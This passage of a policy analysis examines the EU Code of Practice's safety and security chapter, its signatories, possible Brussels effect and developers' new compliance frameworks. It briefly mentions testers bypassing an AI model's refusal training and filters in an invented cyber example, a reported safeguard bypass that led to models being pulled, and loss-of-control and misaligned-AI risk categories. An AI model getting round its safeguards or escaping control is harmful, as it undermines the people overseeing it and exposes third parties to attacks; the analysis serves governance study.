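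Signatories send the AI Office the report by the time they release the model, redacting only what national security laws require. A signatory acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The chapter doesn't require the AI Office's approval for release, so the developer makes the decision and the AI Office can examine its reasoning afterwards.

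The signatory must update the report when something materially undermines the report's reasoning. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

The last three commitments concern the organisation around these decisions. Under Commitment 8, a signatory assigns responsibility for systemic risk to named people, gives them enough staff, money and computing power, and promotes a culture in which employees can object. Commitment 9 sets deadlines for an initial report of a serious incident, which range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, with five days for a cybersecurity breach. Commitment 10 covers publication and record-keeping, and requires signatories to keep the main technical documentation for at least ten years.

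The duty to publish is the weakest of these. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this condition because it gives outsiders little basis for examining the companies' decisions.

### A shorter route for similar models

Many new models are smaller or cheaper versions of existing ones, and repeating every step for each of them would use up staff time without revealing much. Appendix 2 therefore reduces the duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares the new model with a safe reference model, which it must know well enough to make the comparison. The new model qualifies if:

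- it raises no materially different risk scenario;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- the developer has no other reason to think that its risk is materially greater.

The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for cyber offence but not for biological weapons. Where it qualifies, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer doesn't need to provide the six-monthly updates either. Campos gave the example of a company that releases a large model and two smaller ones together. If the company can show that the large model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, most of its work goes into the large one.

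A reference model must normally have completed the full process, but a model placed on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025 can serve without having done so, provided the developer has no reason to believe that its risks are unacceptable. Some of the companies' earlier judgements about acceptable risk therefore carry over into the new regime. The exception should matter less as new models outperform those of mid-2025, because a model more capable than its reference model can't use the shorter route. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full process.

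### A worked example: an eight-hour cyber threshold

METR's template lets readers follow one risk from tier to decision. The tiers are METR's own examples, and the Code doesn't prescribe them. METR warns that the safeguards it lists may not be sufficient.

The first cyber tier describes a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, at no greater cost than hiring human experts. To make this measurable, METR says a model reaches the tier when it can solve, with 50 percent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The second tier uses the same test with challenges that take 40 hours.

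Suppose a developer adopts both tiers and tests a new model. The results here are invented:

| Time a median expert needs | Challenges the model solves |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 46% |
| 16 hours | 27% |

The model falls below 50 percent somewhere between four and eight hours. Interpolating between those two results on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of time counts equally, gives just under seven hours. The model hasn't reached the first tier on the raw result.

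The developer must now add its safety margin. Suppose users of its previous models found better tools and prompts after release, which typically extended this figure by half. Seven hours then becomes more than ten, and the developer should treat the model as having reached the first tier. With any margin below about 16 percent, the same model would stay below that tier. The Code requires the developer to justify its margin, but the result still depends on the margin it chooses.

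At ten hours, the model is well below the 40-hour tier, so the framework still has a tier the model hasn't reached. If a later model passed 40 hours, the developer would have to define a third tier.

Under METR's template, the first tier requires several safeguards before release. The developer must check the identity of anyone who wants the model's advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, and make its best effort to train the model to refuse harmful requests and to filter its inputs and outputs. The developer also needs strong protection against theft before development begins, when there is no model to test, so it has to predict which tier the model will reach. This is one reason the Code requires forecasts.

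The tier doesn't show how much harm the model would cause. METR notes that benchmark scores don't map clearly to real-world harm. Aguirre, Brass Gershovich and colleagues (2025) tried to link the two with nine cyber risk models. These risk models break an attack into steps and estimate how AI affects the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the resulting damage.

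A simplified version, again with invented numbers, multiplies these four quantities. Without the model, 20 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs €50 million:

20 × 5 × 0.02 × €50 million = €100 million a year

With the unprotected model, there are 30 groups, each attempts eight attacks, and 4 percent succeed:

30 × 8 × 0.04 × €50 million = €480 million a year

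The model would therefore add €380 million of expected damage a year. Suppose the developer's framework allows at most €150 million per model, with the margin for error already included. The developer trains the model to refuse requests for help with attacks and adds filters, but outside testers bypass them within two days. The developer concludes that these safeguards prevent only a quarter of the added damage, which leaves €285 million. The risk is unacceptable under the developer's own rule, so Measure 4.2 prohibits it from releasing the model in this form.

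The developer then restricts the advanced hacking abilities to customers whose identity it has checked, and tests again. It estimates that the safeguards prevent three quarters of the added damage. The remaining €95 million is below its limit, so it releases the model and explains its reasoning to the AI Office.

If the developer had set its limit at €300 million, it could have released the model after the first round, with filters that testers had bypassed. The tier, the test results and the safeguards would have been the same. The Code would require the developer to justify the higher limit, but it contains no figure that would rule that limit out.

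### Should developers set their own level?

The chapter controls the developer's procedure closely but leaves most of the decisive values open:

| Element | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Four specified risks, and a process for finding others | Which other risks count as systemic, and which scenarios to study |
| Systemic risk tiers | Measurable capabilities, with at least one tier the model hasn't reached | The number of tiers and the level of each |
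| Testing | State-of-the-art methods, usually with outside evaluators | Which tests to use, and which score means that a model has reached a tier |
| Risk estimate | Probability and severity for each risk | Whether to use numbers or words |
| Safety margin | Three kinds of uncertainty to consider | The size of the margin |
| Safeguards | Robustness against attack, and a list of security objectives | Which safety measures to use, and alternatives to listed security measures |
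| Decision | No proceeding while a risk is unacceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
| Reporting | Contents and deadlines | The argument for proceeding |

Critics object to the discretion in the right-hand column because the companies have a financial interest in how they use it. CSET noted that commercial interests could easily make companies less cautious when they decide how much risk to impose on society. Papadatos argued that regulators should eventually set explicit limits, as they do in other high-risk industries. The US aviation regulator, for example, accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Aircraft manufacturers have to show that they meet this limit and can't set their own.

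Still, a developer that has to commit to its level in advance is more constrained than one that decides on release day. CSET considered this the critical feature of the tiers, because it prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance shortly before a release. That is somewhat too optimistic, since signatories can update their frameworks and the chapter doesn't clearly require a waiting period between an update and the release that depends on it. A company could raise a tier when a promising model approached it. It would have to record the change and its reasons in the changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, so it could hardly hide the change from the regulator, but the public might never learn of it.

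In the chapter's recitals, the drafters argued for flexibility because the best methods for making these models safe are still developing. They wrote that a developer that achieves equal or better safety by other, more efficient means should get credit for it. A rule that fixed today's methods could prevent companies from adopting better ones. In their separate statement, the chairs also recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office, evidently because they expected the chapter to become out of date.

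Campos added that rules about outcomes are harder to exploit than rules about particular tests. If the Code set a maximum score on one benchmark, a company could keep its model below that score while the model became more dangerous in ways the benchmark didn't measure. Under the chapter, each measure serves the broader duty to keep risk acceptable, so passing a test isn't enough if the company has other reasons to think the model is dangerous.

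Fixed levels would also be hard to choose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) draws on discussions among the industry body's member companies. It describes clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk as "inherently difficult" to establish, because new vulnerabilities keep appearing while others disappear, and an advanced ability can soon become routine for defenders. The members have an interest in keeping their discretion, but the point is sound, because a threshold of eight hours could be too strict or too lenient within a year.

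This argument is weaker for biological weapons, where companies' policies have converged. METR tied its example tier to the performance of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had all adopted biological safeguards as a precaution. The EU could make that level a minimum for every signatory. That minimum would ask little of these three companies and would mainly constrain a developer that wanted to set its first tier higher.

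A common capability level would not settle the harder question of how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. Papadatos conceded that regulators can't yet define such limits for every risk, because AI risk management is still at an early stage. Aviation regulators can check their figure against decades of flights and accidents, but there is no comparable record for an AI-assisted pandemic. Even a precise legal limit would therefore depend on estimates produced largely by developers.

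## Who signed, who refused, and why do developers outside Europe take part?

Most of the leading American developers have signed the Code, although signing is voluntary. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers were not on the list.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
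|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters, and had a frontier safety framework in METR's comparison | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Signed all three chapters, but not in METR's comparison | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
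| Not on the list, but in METR's comparison | G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Not on the list, and not in METR's comparison | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Seven of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared have accepted the safety chapter. Not all of the other five have refused as Meta has, since a company that sells no model with systemic risk in the EU does not have to demonstrate compliance with Article 55.

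The number of signatories is a poor guide to frontier safety. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on signing, companies that neither build nor plan to build a model with systemic risk may sign the safety chapter if they name the models they will apply it to. Few of the 21 signatories are likely to have a model with systemic risk, so for many of them signing the chapter is probably a statement of goodwill.

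The list has also changed. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. A copy of the European Commission's page from mid-April 2026 lists 28 full signatories, but by 1 August, the day before the Commission's enforcement powers began, there were 21. Eight had been removed (Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing), and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission's page gives no reason for the removals, though signatories may withdraw at any time. None of the eight appears in METR's comparison, so the changes hardly affect frontier developers. In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) still named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories.

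### What the companies said

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also expected it to slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and to hold back European companies that build on them.

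Kaplan's objection about scope has some merit, because the safety chapter includes outside evaluators, a 20-day testing period and random samples of a model's answers, none of which appear in Article 55 of the AI Act. But a developer that finds the Code excessive can comply with the Act in another way. Meta also had its own capability thresholds, so its refusal to sign was an objection more to the EU's procedure than to limits.

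Meta does not reject every voluntary EU code. By August 2026 it had accepted a separate one on labelling AI-generated content, according to De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*.

xAI split its decision. At the end of July 2025 it announced that it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter, but it called other requirements of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". A company that trains on large amounts of other people's text has an obvious commercial reason to avoid promises about copyright. The safety chapter was evidently easier to accept, and xAI already had a safety framework with thresholds when METR made its comparison.

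Not all the companies that signed the whole code were enthusiastic. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced that Google would sign, but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could harm European AI. Meta and xAI made some of the same complaints but reached the opposite decision. A company may therefore sign because it thinks the alternative is worse, rather than because it agrees with the rules.

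Anthropic was more positive. It announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign because the Code advanced "transparency, safety and accountability", values it said it had long championed. It presented the Code as close to its existing practices, which is a good reason to sign but also implies that signing would not require Anthropic to change much.

OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, the day after the Code was published, that it intended to sign, and linked the decision to its plans to expand in Europe. It also argued that Europe had focused too much on regulation and should now help its companies to build. A year later, as enforcement approached, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

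All these statements are public relations as well as explanations. A company that signs wants credit for being responsible, and one that refuses wants to press Brussels to weaken the rules. The companies' actions in Europe are better evidence of how much the Code burdens them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code despite the US government's hostility to the EU's approach. In April 2025, while the Code was still a draft, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose it. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected any pre-emptive regulation of AI, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

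### What a signature changes

A signatory gets an agreed format for showing that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, so a signatory knows which questions to expect. The AI Office also allowed for a settling-in period. If a signatory hadn't implemented every commitment immediately, for example the cybersecurity measures, the office would treat it as acting in good faith and not necessarily as having broken its promise.

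Companies that opt out of a chapter lose these benefits for the duties it covers. xAI can rely on the Code to show that it meets its safety and security duties, but it must show compliance on transparency and copyright another way.

Signatories also get regular access to the regulator. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which first met on 30 January 2026. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the taskforce coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research. Its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The Code leaves words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" open, so signatories that discuss what these words mean in practice may have some influence on how strictly the AI Office interprets them. Meta gave up this opportunity when it refused to sign.

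A company that refuses to sign still has the same duties under the AI Act. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will understand less about what they do.

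The gap analysis makes it hard for a developer to avoid the Code entirely by refusing to sign. Suppose Meta tests a model for five days without outside evaluators. It hasn't promised to do anything else, and it may have a good argument that five days are enough. But the AI Office would probably compare this with the 20 days that the Code treats as normal, and Meta would have to explain the difference. A signatory that cut its testing short would have to give a similar explanation. Signing therefore makes less difference than the public argument over it suggests.

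A developer that already has most of the policies the Code requires saves work by signing. This explains why companies that have decided to sell in Europe sign, but not whether they will follow European rules elsewhere.

### The conditions for a Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the name "Brussels effect" to the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, first in an article of 2012 and then in a book of 2020. In her account, companies adopt EU standards worldwide because this is cheaper than maintaining several standards, and Brussels doesn't have to negotiate with anyone. She identified five conditions:

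- the EU's market is large enough that companies don't want to leave it;
- the EU has the expertise and legal powers to make and enforce rules;
- its rules are stricter than those elsewhere;
- the rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers;
- companies can't cheaply divide their products between the EU and other markets.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied a revised version of this theory to the AI Act when it was still a proposal. It distinguished the "de jure" effect, in which other governments copy EU rules, from the "de facto" effect, the relevant one here, in which companies follow those rules abroad even though no law there requires it.

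A company makes two decisions, which may happen together. It decides whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell the EU version everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profits outside the EU. In simplified form, the company sells one version worldwide if:

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is the company's revenue outside the EU from the compliant version, and V₁ is the cost of compliance that grows with the number of customers, such as staff who review flagged conversations. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate, non-compliant version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with that version, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The formula leaves out the fixed cost of complying in the EU because the company has to pay it either way.

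In an invented example, a developer would earn €10 billion outside the EU with a model that ignored EU rules. A compliant model would earn €100 million less there, because some customers dislike its restrictions, and running its safeguards for those markets would cost another €50 million. For simplicity, V₂ and F are zero. Selling the compliant model everywhere would therefore leave the developer with €9.85 billion from outside the EU. If a separate version required a second training run for €500 million, the developer would keep only €9.5 billion, so it would sell the compliant model everywhere. If it could instead switch off a filter for users outside the EU, and maintaining two settings cost €5 million, it would keep €9.995 billion, so it would offer different versions inside and outside the EU.

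In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for some general AI systems and foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The effect would depend partly on whether the final Act covered these models, which it does, and on whether compliance required changes early in development.

### Do frontier models meet the first four conditions?

The EU is plainly a large enough market for the leading developers to want access to it. The decisions of companies such as Google, which criticised the Code but signed it anyway, support this. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that EU rules are more likely to shape companies' conduct elsewhere when a few multinationals dominate the market, because they can all adopt the stricter standard without losing ground to each other. They cite the EU's voluntary code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which large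 companies including Google and Facebook implemented worldwide. The frontier AI market is similarly concentrated, though Meta's refusal to sign shows that companies don't always act together.

Regulatory capacity is less certain. In 2022 the plan depended mainly on national authorities, and the Commission expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 additional people. The AI Office now supervises general-purpose models centrally, which partly avoids that problem. According to Arab 48, the Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. In late August 2026 it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, but this shows only that it has begun to ask questions.

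The third condition, stricter rules, matters most for risk thresholds. If the EU requires only what companies already do or other governments already require, it has nothing to export. The Code's procedural requirements are demanding, with deadlines, a defined list of risks and a regulator that reads signatories' unredacted policies. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser. In it, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee, as described in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord has no penalties and no rules on who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

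However, the Code is hardly stricter than the companies' own policies on the level of acceptable risk, because each signatory sets that level itself. The theory therefore predicts that European procedures could spread abroad, but not a European limit on risk. The Code's safety margins and compulsory risk domains could still indirectly influence thresholds by forcing companies to reconsider them.

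The fourth condition holds for customers but less well for developers. A European hospital or software company can't easily move its purchases out of the EU, and the Act covers imported models. But Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that some developers would offer products elsewhere first and bear the cost of compliance in Europe later. They expected smaller companies to react more strongly than large ones, which already have compliance departments.

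### Can a developer serve Europe a different model?

The fifth condition depends on how deep in the product the company must make changes. Siegmann and Anderljung call a change near the start of development "early forking", because the company must then build two products in parallel. A change at the surface is much cheaper. For example, after the authorities revised driver-assistance rules in 2018, Tesla restricted Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left cars elsewhere unchanged.

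The safety chapter contains both kinds of requirement. A developer that filters dangerous biology out of its training data would need a second training run to produce an unfiltered version for other markets. For the largest models this would be extremely expensive, so the developer would probably release a single version. Protection against theft can't be limited to Europe either, because a thief could copy all of the model's parameters from an American data centre.

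By contrast, developers can vary their identity checks, user monitoring and question-and-answer filters by country. They mainly need to know where a customer is, which Siegmann and Anderljung expected to be cheap to find out, for example by checking internet addresses.

Developers may not be able to satisfy the Code by applying safeguards only in Europe, even where that is technically easy. For the most serious risks, a safeguard has to work almost everywhere to be much use in Europe. Privacy rules protect the person using the service, so a European setting can protect Europeans, but a filter against cyberattacks is meant to stop the user from harming somebody else. If a developer removed the filter outside Europe, a criminal in another country could use the unfiltered version to attack a European power grid, and the developer would have trouble explaining to the AI Office why the risk to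 the Union was acceptable.

Documentation is the hardest part of compliance to limit to Europe, because a Model Report mostly describes what the model can do, which is the same everywhere. The developer can keep the report confidential and send it only to the AI Office, but the research behind it applies to the model that all its customers use. This suggests that the Code's most likely effect outside Europe is on testing and record-keeping for models that companies sell worldwide.

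### Delayed and withheld launches

For several years, companies have launched AI products late in Europe or not at all. The broadest evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares their US launches with their launches in the EU and the UK.

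The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU, or about 41 models, and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. Delays became less common over time, and publicly released models had none in the first five months of 2026.

Customers rarely had to wait for the highest-ranked model. GovAI found one such case in the EU, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. Developers there could use the model through Anthropic's API on the same day as developers in the US.

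GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the two markets mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, particularly the rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays.

That finding is limited because the Act's duties for general-purpose models covered only ten months of the period, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026. GovAI also had to infer the reasons for delays from public sources, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator when its product isn't ready. The comparison with the UK is still informative because the UK isn't subject to the AI Act and Meta had an above-average rate of delays there too. The Code alone therefore can't explain Meta's record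 of delays, and most of the period came before the Code existed.

A company that publishes a model's parameters can't filter what European users do with them, but it can restrict the licence. Meta did this in April 2025 with its Llama 4 models, which process images as well as text. The licence withheld the right to use them from people living in the EU and companies based there. The Code appeared three months later, so the restriction wasn't a reaction to its final text.

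The dispute over American companies' motives began before the Code existed. When Google launched its AI-written search summaries in the US in May 2024, it left Europe out. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, reported that many European policymakers suspected American companies of delaying products to make a political point. The companies insisted that they were being careful, citing data protection law, the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition rules for large platforms) and the AI Act, and both explanations could be true of the same launch.

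Delays have continued since enforcement began. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (October 2026) listed Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots as products that had launched in the US but largely not in the EU. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, so signing evidently doesn't guarantee a European launch.

Apple kept the new Siri off iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU but not in the UK, and it is difficult to identify the rule responsible. Apple said it was looking for a solution that preserved privacy and security. The exact reasons are unknown, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Ben Wood, an analyst at CCS Insight quoted there, blamed closed parts of Apple's system, including the private cloud that processes users' requests. That dispute is about Apple's platform and has no clear connection with thresholds for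 catastrophic risk.

Europeans can also lose access to models because of US government decisions. Anthropic first limited its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities, then released a more restricted version, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. Three days later, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the US government ordered both models offline worldwide, citing a claimed way to bypass the safeguards. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

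A frontier developer would gain little under the Code by delaying a model's release in Europe. There is no approval to wait for, and the developer has to do much of the testing before the release, whenever that is. A delay would make more sense if the company expected the AI Office to reject its reasoning, or if it first wanted to see how strictly the office treated a competitor.

### Can a developer stay out altogether?

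A developer can avoid the duties by keeping its model entirely off the EU market, but it gives up the revenue there. Keeping a model in-house may not be enough, because in the Commission's view the duties can apply to a model used only internally if that use is essential to a product. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies against assuming that models they never release are outside the Act. An American company that sold Europeans a weaker model while using a stronger one to run the service could therefore still have duties for the stronger model.

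Chinese developers may have more reason not to sign the Code. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect on China less likely because its dominant technology companies mostly operated at home, and those that also operated abroad often already offered separate products there. The Act still applies to any that sell models in Europe, but those without a large European business have less to lose by ignoring the Code.

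## What do developers now document because of the Code?

Since the Code appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a document for regulators in addition to their existing safety policies, while Google has expanded the policy it already had. OpenAI's document is the most clearly connected to the Code, because OpenAI explains in it which legal duties the document is meant to meet.

### OpenAI's second framework

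OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, about two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. In California, the document is the safety framework that Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish. In the EU, OpenAI calls it the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework. Signatories must give the AI Office their full frameworks.

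The older Preparedness Framework, introduced in 2023 and revised in April 2025, three months before the Code appeared, remains OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI calls it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and says the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. The two can differ, since the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new framework refers readers to an appendix of the old one for details of who decides on a release.

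Much of the new document therefore restates existing policy, including the biological tiers. The additions mostly concern legal responsibility and upkeep. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's models in the EU and is responsible for following the Code, while an American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible under California's law. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI doesn't say whether they could block a release that the American leadership wanted.

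OpenAI will assess the framework at least once every 12 months. If it finds that it hasn't followed the Code, it promises to write and carry out a corrective plan. Material changes go to the Irish board and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI will also publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days, the same deadline as in California's law. The Code requires a changelog too, but sets a deadline only for sending the new version to the AI Office.

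### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. In the announcement, Anthropic described it as the company's compliance framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", without mentioning the Code or a separate European document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, treats both the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks as responses to the EU's rules as well as California's.

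Like OpenAI, Anthropic kept its older policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. It describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. According to a page Anthropic updated in July 2026, the voluntary policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework covers cyber offence; sabotage and loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and harmful manipulation. These categories match the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess.

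Anthropic wrote that much of the compliance framework reflects "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". In its view, the benefit of the law is that companies can't quietly abandon these practices later, when models are more capable or competition is fiercer. Written commitments can have this effect even if they contain nothing new when published.

Developers have a practical reason to keep legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It is unclear what counts as a violation, but a company that put its most ambitious promises in that framework would be taking a legal risk. It can limit the framework to the minimum and make further promises in a second, voluntary document.

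The disadvantage of separate policies is that readers have to compare them to learn what a company has promised, and the stricter promise may be the one regulators can't enforce. The GovAI team member considers separate policies unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single framework.

### Google's expanded framework, and the other signatories

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published 17 April 2026) mentions neither the Code nor the AI Act, but some of its vocabulary is very close to theirs. Its glossary describes frontier models as showing "significant generality" and performing "a wide range of distinctive tasks", which is nearly the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. The framework covers severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", which is also the Act's term.

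Google's rule for retesting a modified model is even closer to the Code. Google asks whether new capabilities could "materially undermine the justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable", and the Code uses almost identical wording for when signatories must update a Model Report. Google probably drafted this part with its European obligations in mind. The GovAI post also notes that the new structure makes it easier to see how Google implements some of its regulatory obligations.

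Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have also signed all three chapters. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from Microsoft and Amazon in December 2025 but none from Mistral. The Code's duty to publish even a summary is conditional, so Mistral may be following the Code even if it has published little.

### Which of the Code's demands appear in public?

The Code asks signatories for several things that few companies used to publish. The two newest public documents that describe a company's whole process cover them unevenly:

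| What the Code asks for | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable | Promises a written justification, with the conditions under which it would fail | Lists the considerations that decide whether risk is acceptable |
| Forecast of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | None | None, though "alert thresholds" warn that a model is getting close |
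| Allocated responsibilities | Names companies, boards and an advisory group | Describes a governance structure without naming any body |
| Changelog with reasons | Promises one within 30 days of a material change | Lists the latest changes, mostly without reasons |

**Acceptance criteria.** OpenAI's public summary describes how the company will justify accepting a risk but gives no justification for any particular model. According to the summary, OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of harm against the strength of the safeguards and adds a safety margin. OpenAI also estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It publishes no figures for these estimates or for the margin, so a reader can't tell how much risk OpenAI would accept.

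Google explains more of its reasoning. If a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, Google considers its risk acceptable. If the model reaches one of the levels for misuse, Google can release it once safeguards have reduced the risk to "an acceptable level". That standard is circular, but Google lists what it considers: how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other public models can already do.

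The last of these matters most, because it makes the risk Google will accept depend on what its competitors do. Suppose a rival has released a model with the same biological knowledge and hardly any filters. Google could conclude that its own release adds little risk, and accept safeguards that it would have rejected a year earlier. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since a criminal would presumably use the rival's model anyway. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the others. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this practice could weaken standards collectively.

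The Code may have encouraged Google to write down its risk acceptance criteria. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, ten weeks after the Code, had a section summarising them. Google DeepMind (2025) presented "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of a more detailed account of its risk assessment. The timing is consistent with the Code having had an influence, but a public draft of the Code had been available since at least March, and Google had been revising its framework regularly since 2024.

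Neither company gives a date by which it expects to reach its next tier. The Code requires this estimate in the framework sent to the AI Office, so companies may leave it out of public documents. They have a reason to keep it confidential, since competitors could use it to judge how quickly a company's models are improving. But it is also one of the most useful items for anyone checking whether a company is prepared. A developer that expects its models to reach a dangerous level of ability in six months should already be testing the safeguards for that level.

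**Responsibilities.** Google's public account of who decides has become less specific. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, named three councils that might review the company's plans when a model approached a dangerous level, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Version 3.1 has a single paragraph on governance, in which Google says it has clearly defined responsibilities and ways to escalate problems. The GovAI team member calls this section thin. It doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

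OpenAI and Anthropic had allocated responsibilities before the Code. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, which then went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The Code had little influence on these arrangements, but its effect is easier to see in the new role of OpenAI's Irish board.

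**Changelogs.** Anthropic also kept a changelog before the Code. The one in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers six versions, four of them from before July 2025. Google added short descriptions of its changes in version 3.1, but lists earlier versions with only their dates.

The companies promise less in public about using outside evaluators than the Code requires. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek outside input, and Google writes that it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate". Their full frameworks may contain firmer commitments, but customers and journalists can't rely on those without seeing them.

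### Model Reports in practice

The Model Report is the Code's other main document, and it also has public counterparts. OpenAI produces a Safety and Security Model Report for each covered model and regards it as equivalent to the transparency report that California requires. It publishes details of its assessments in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

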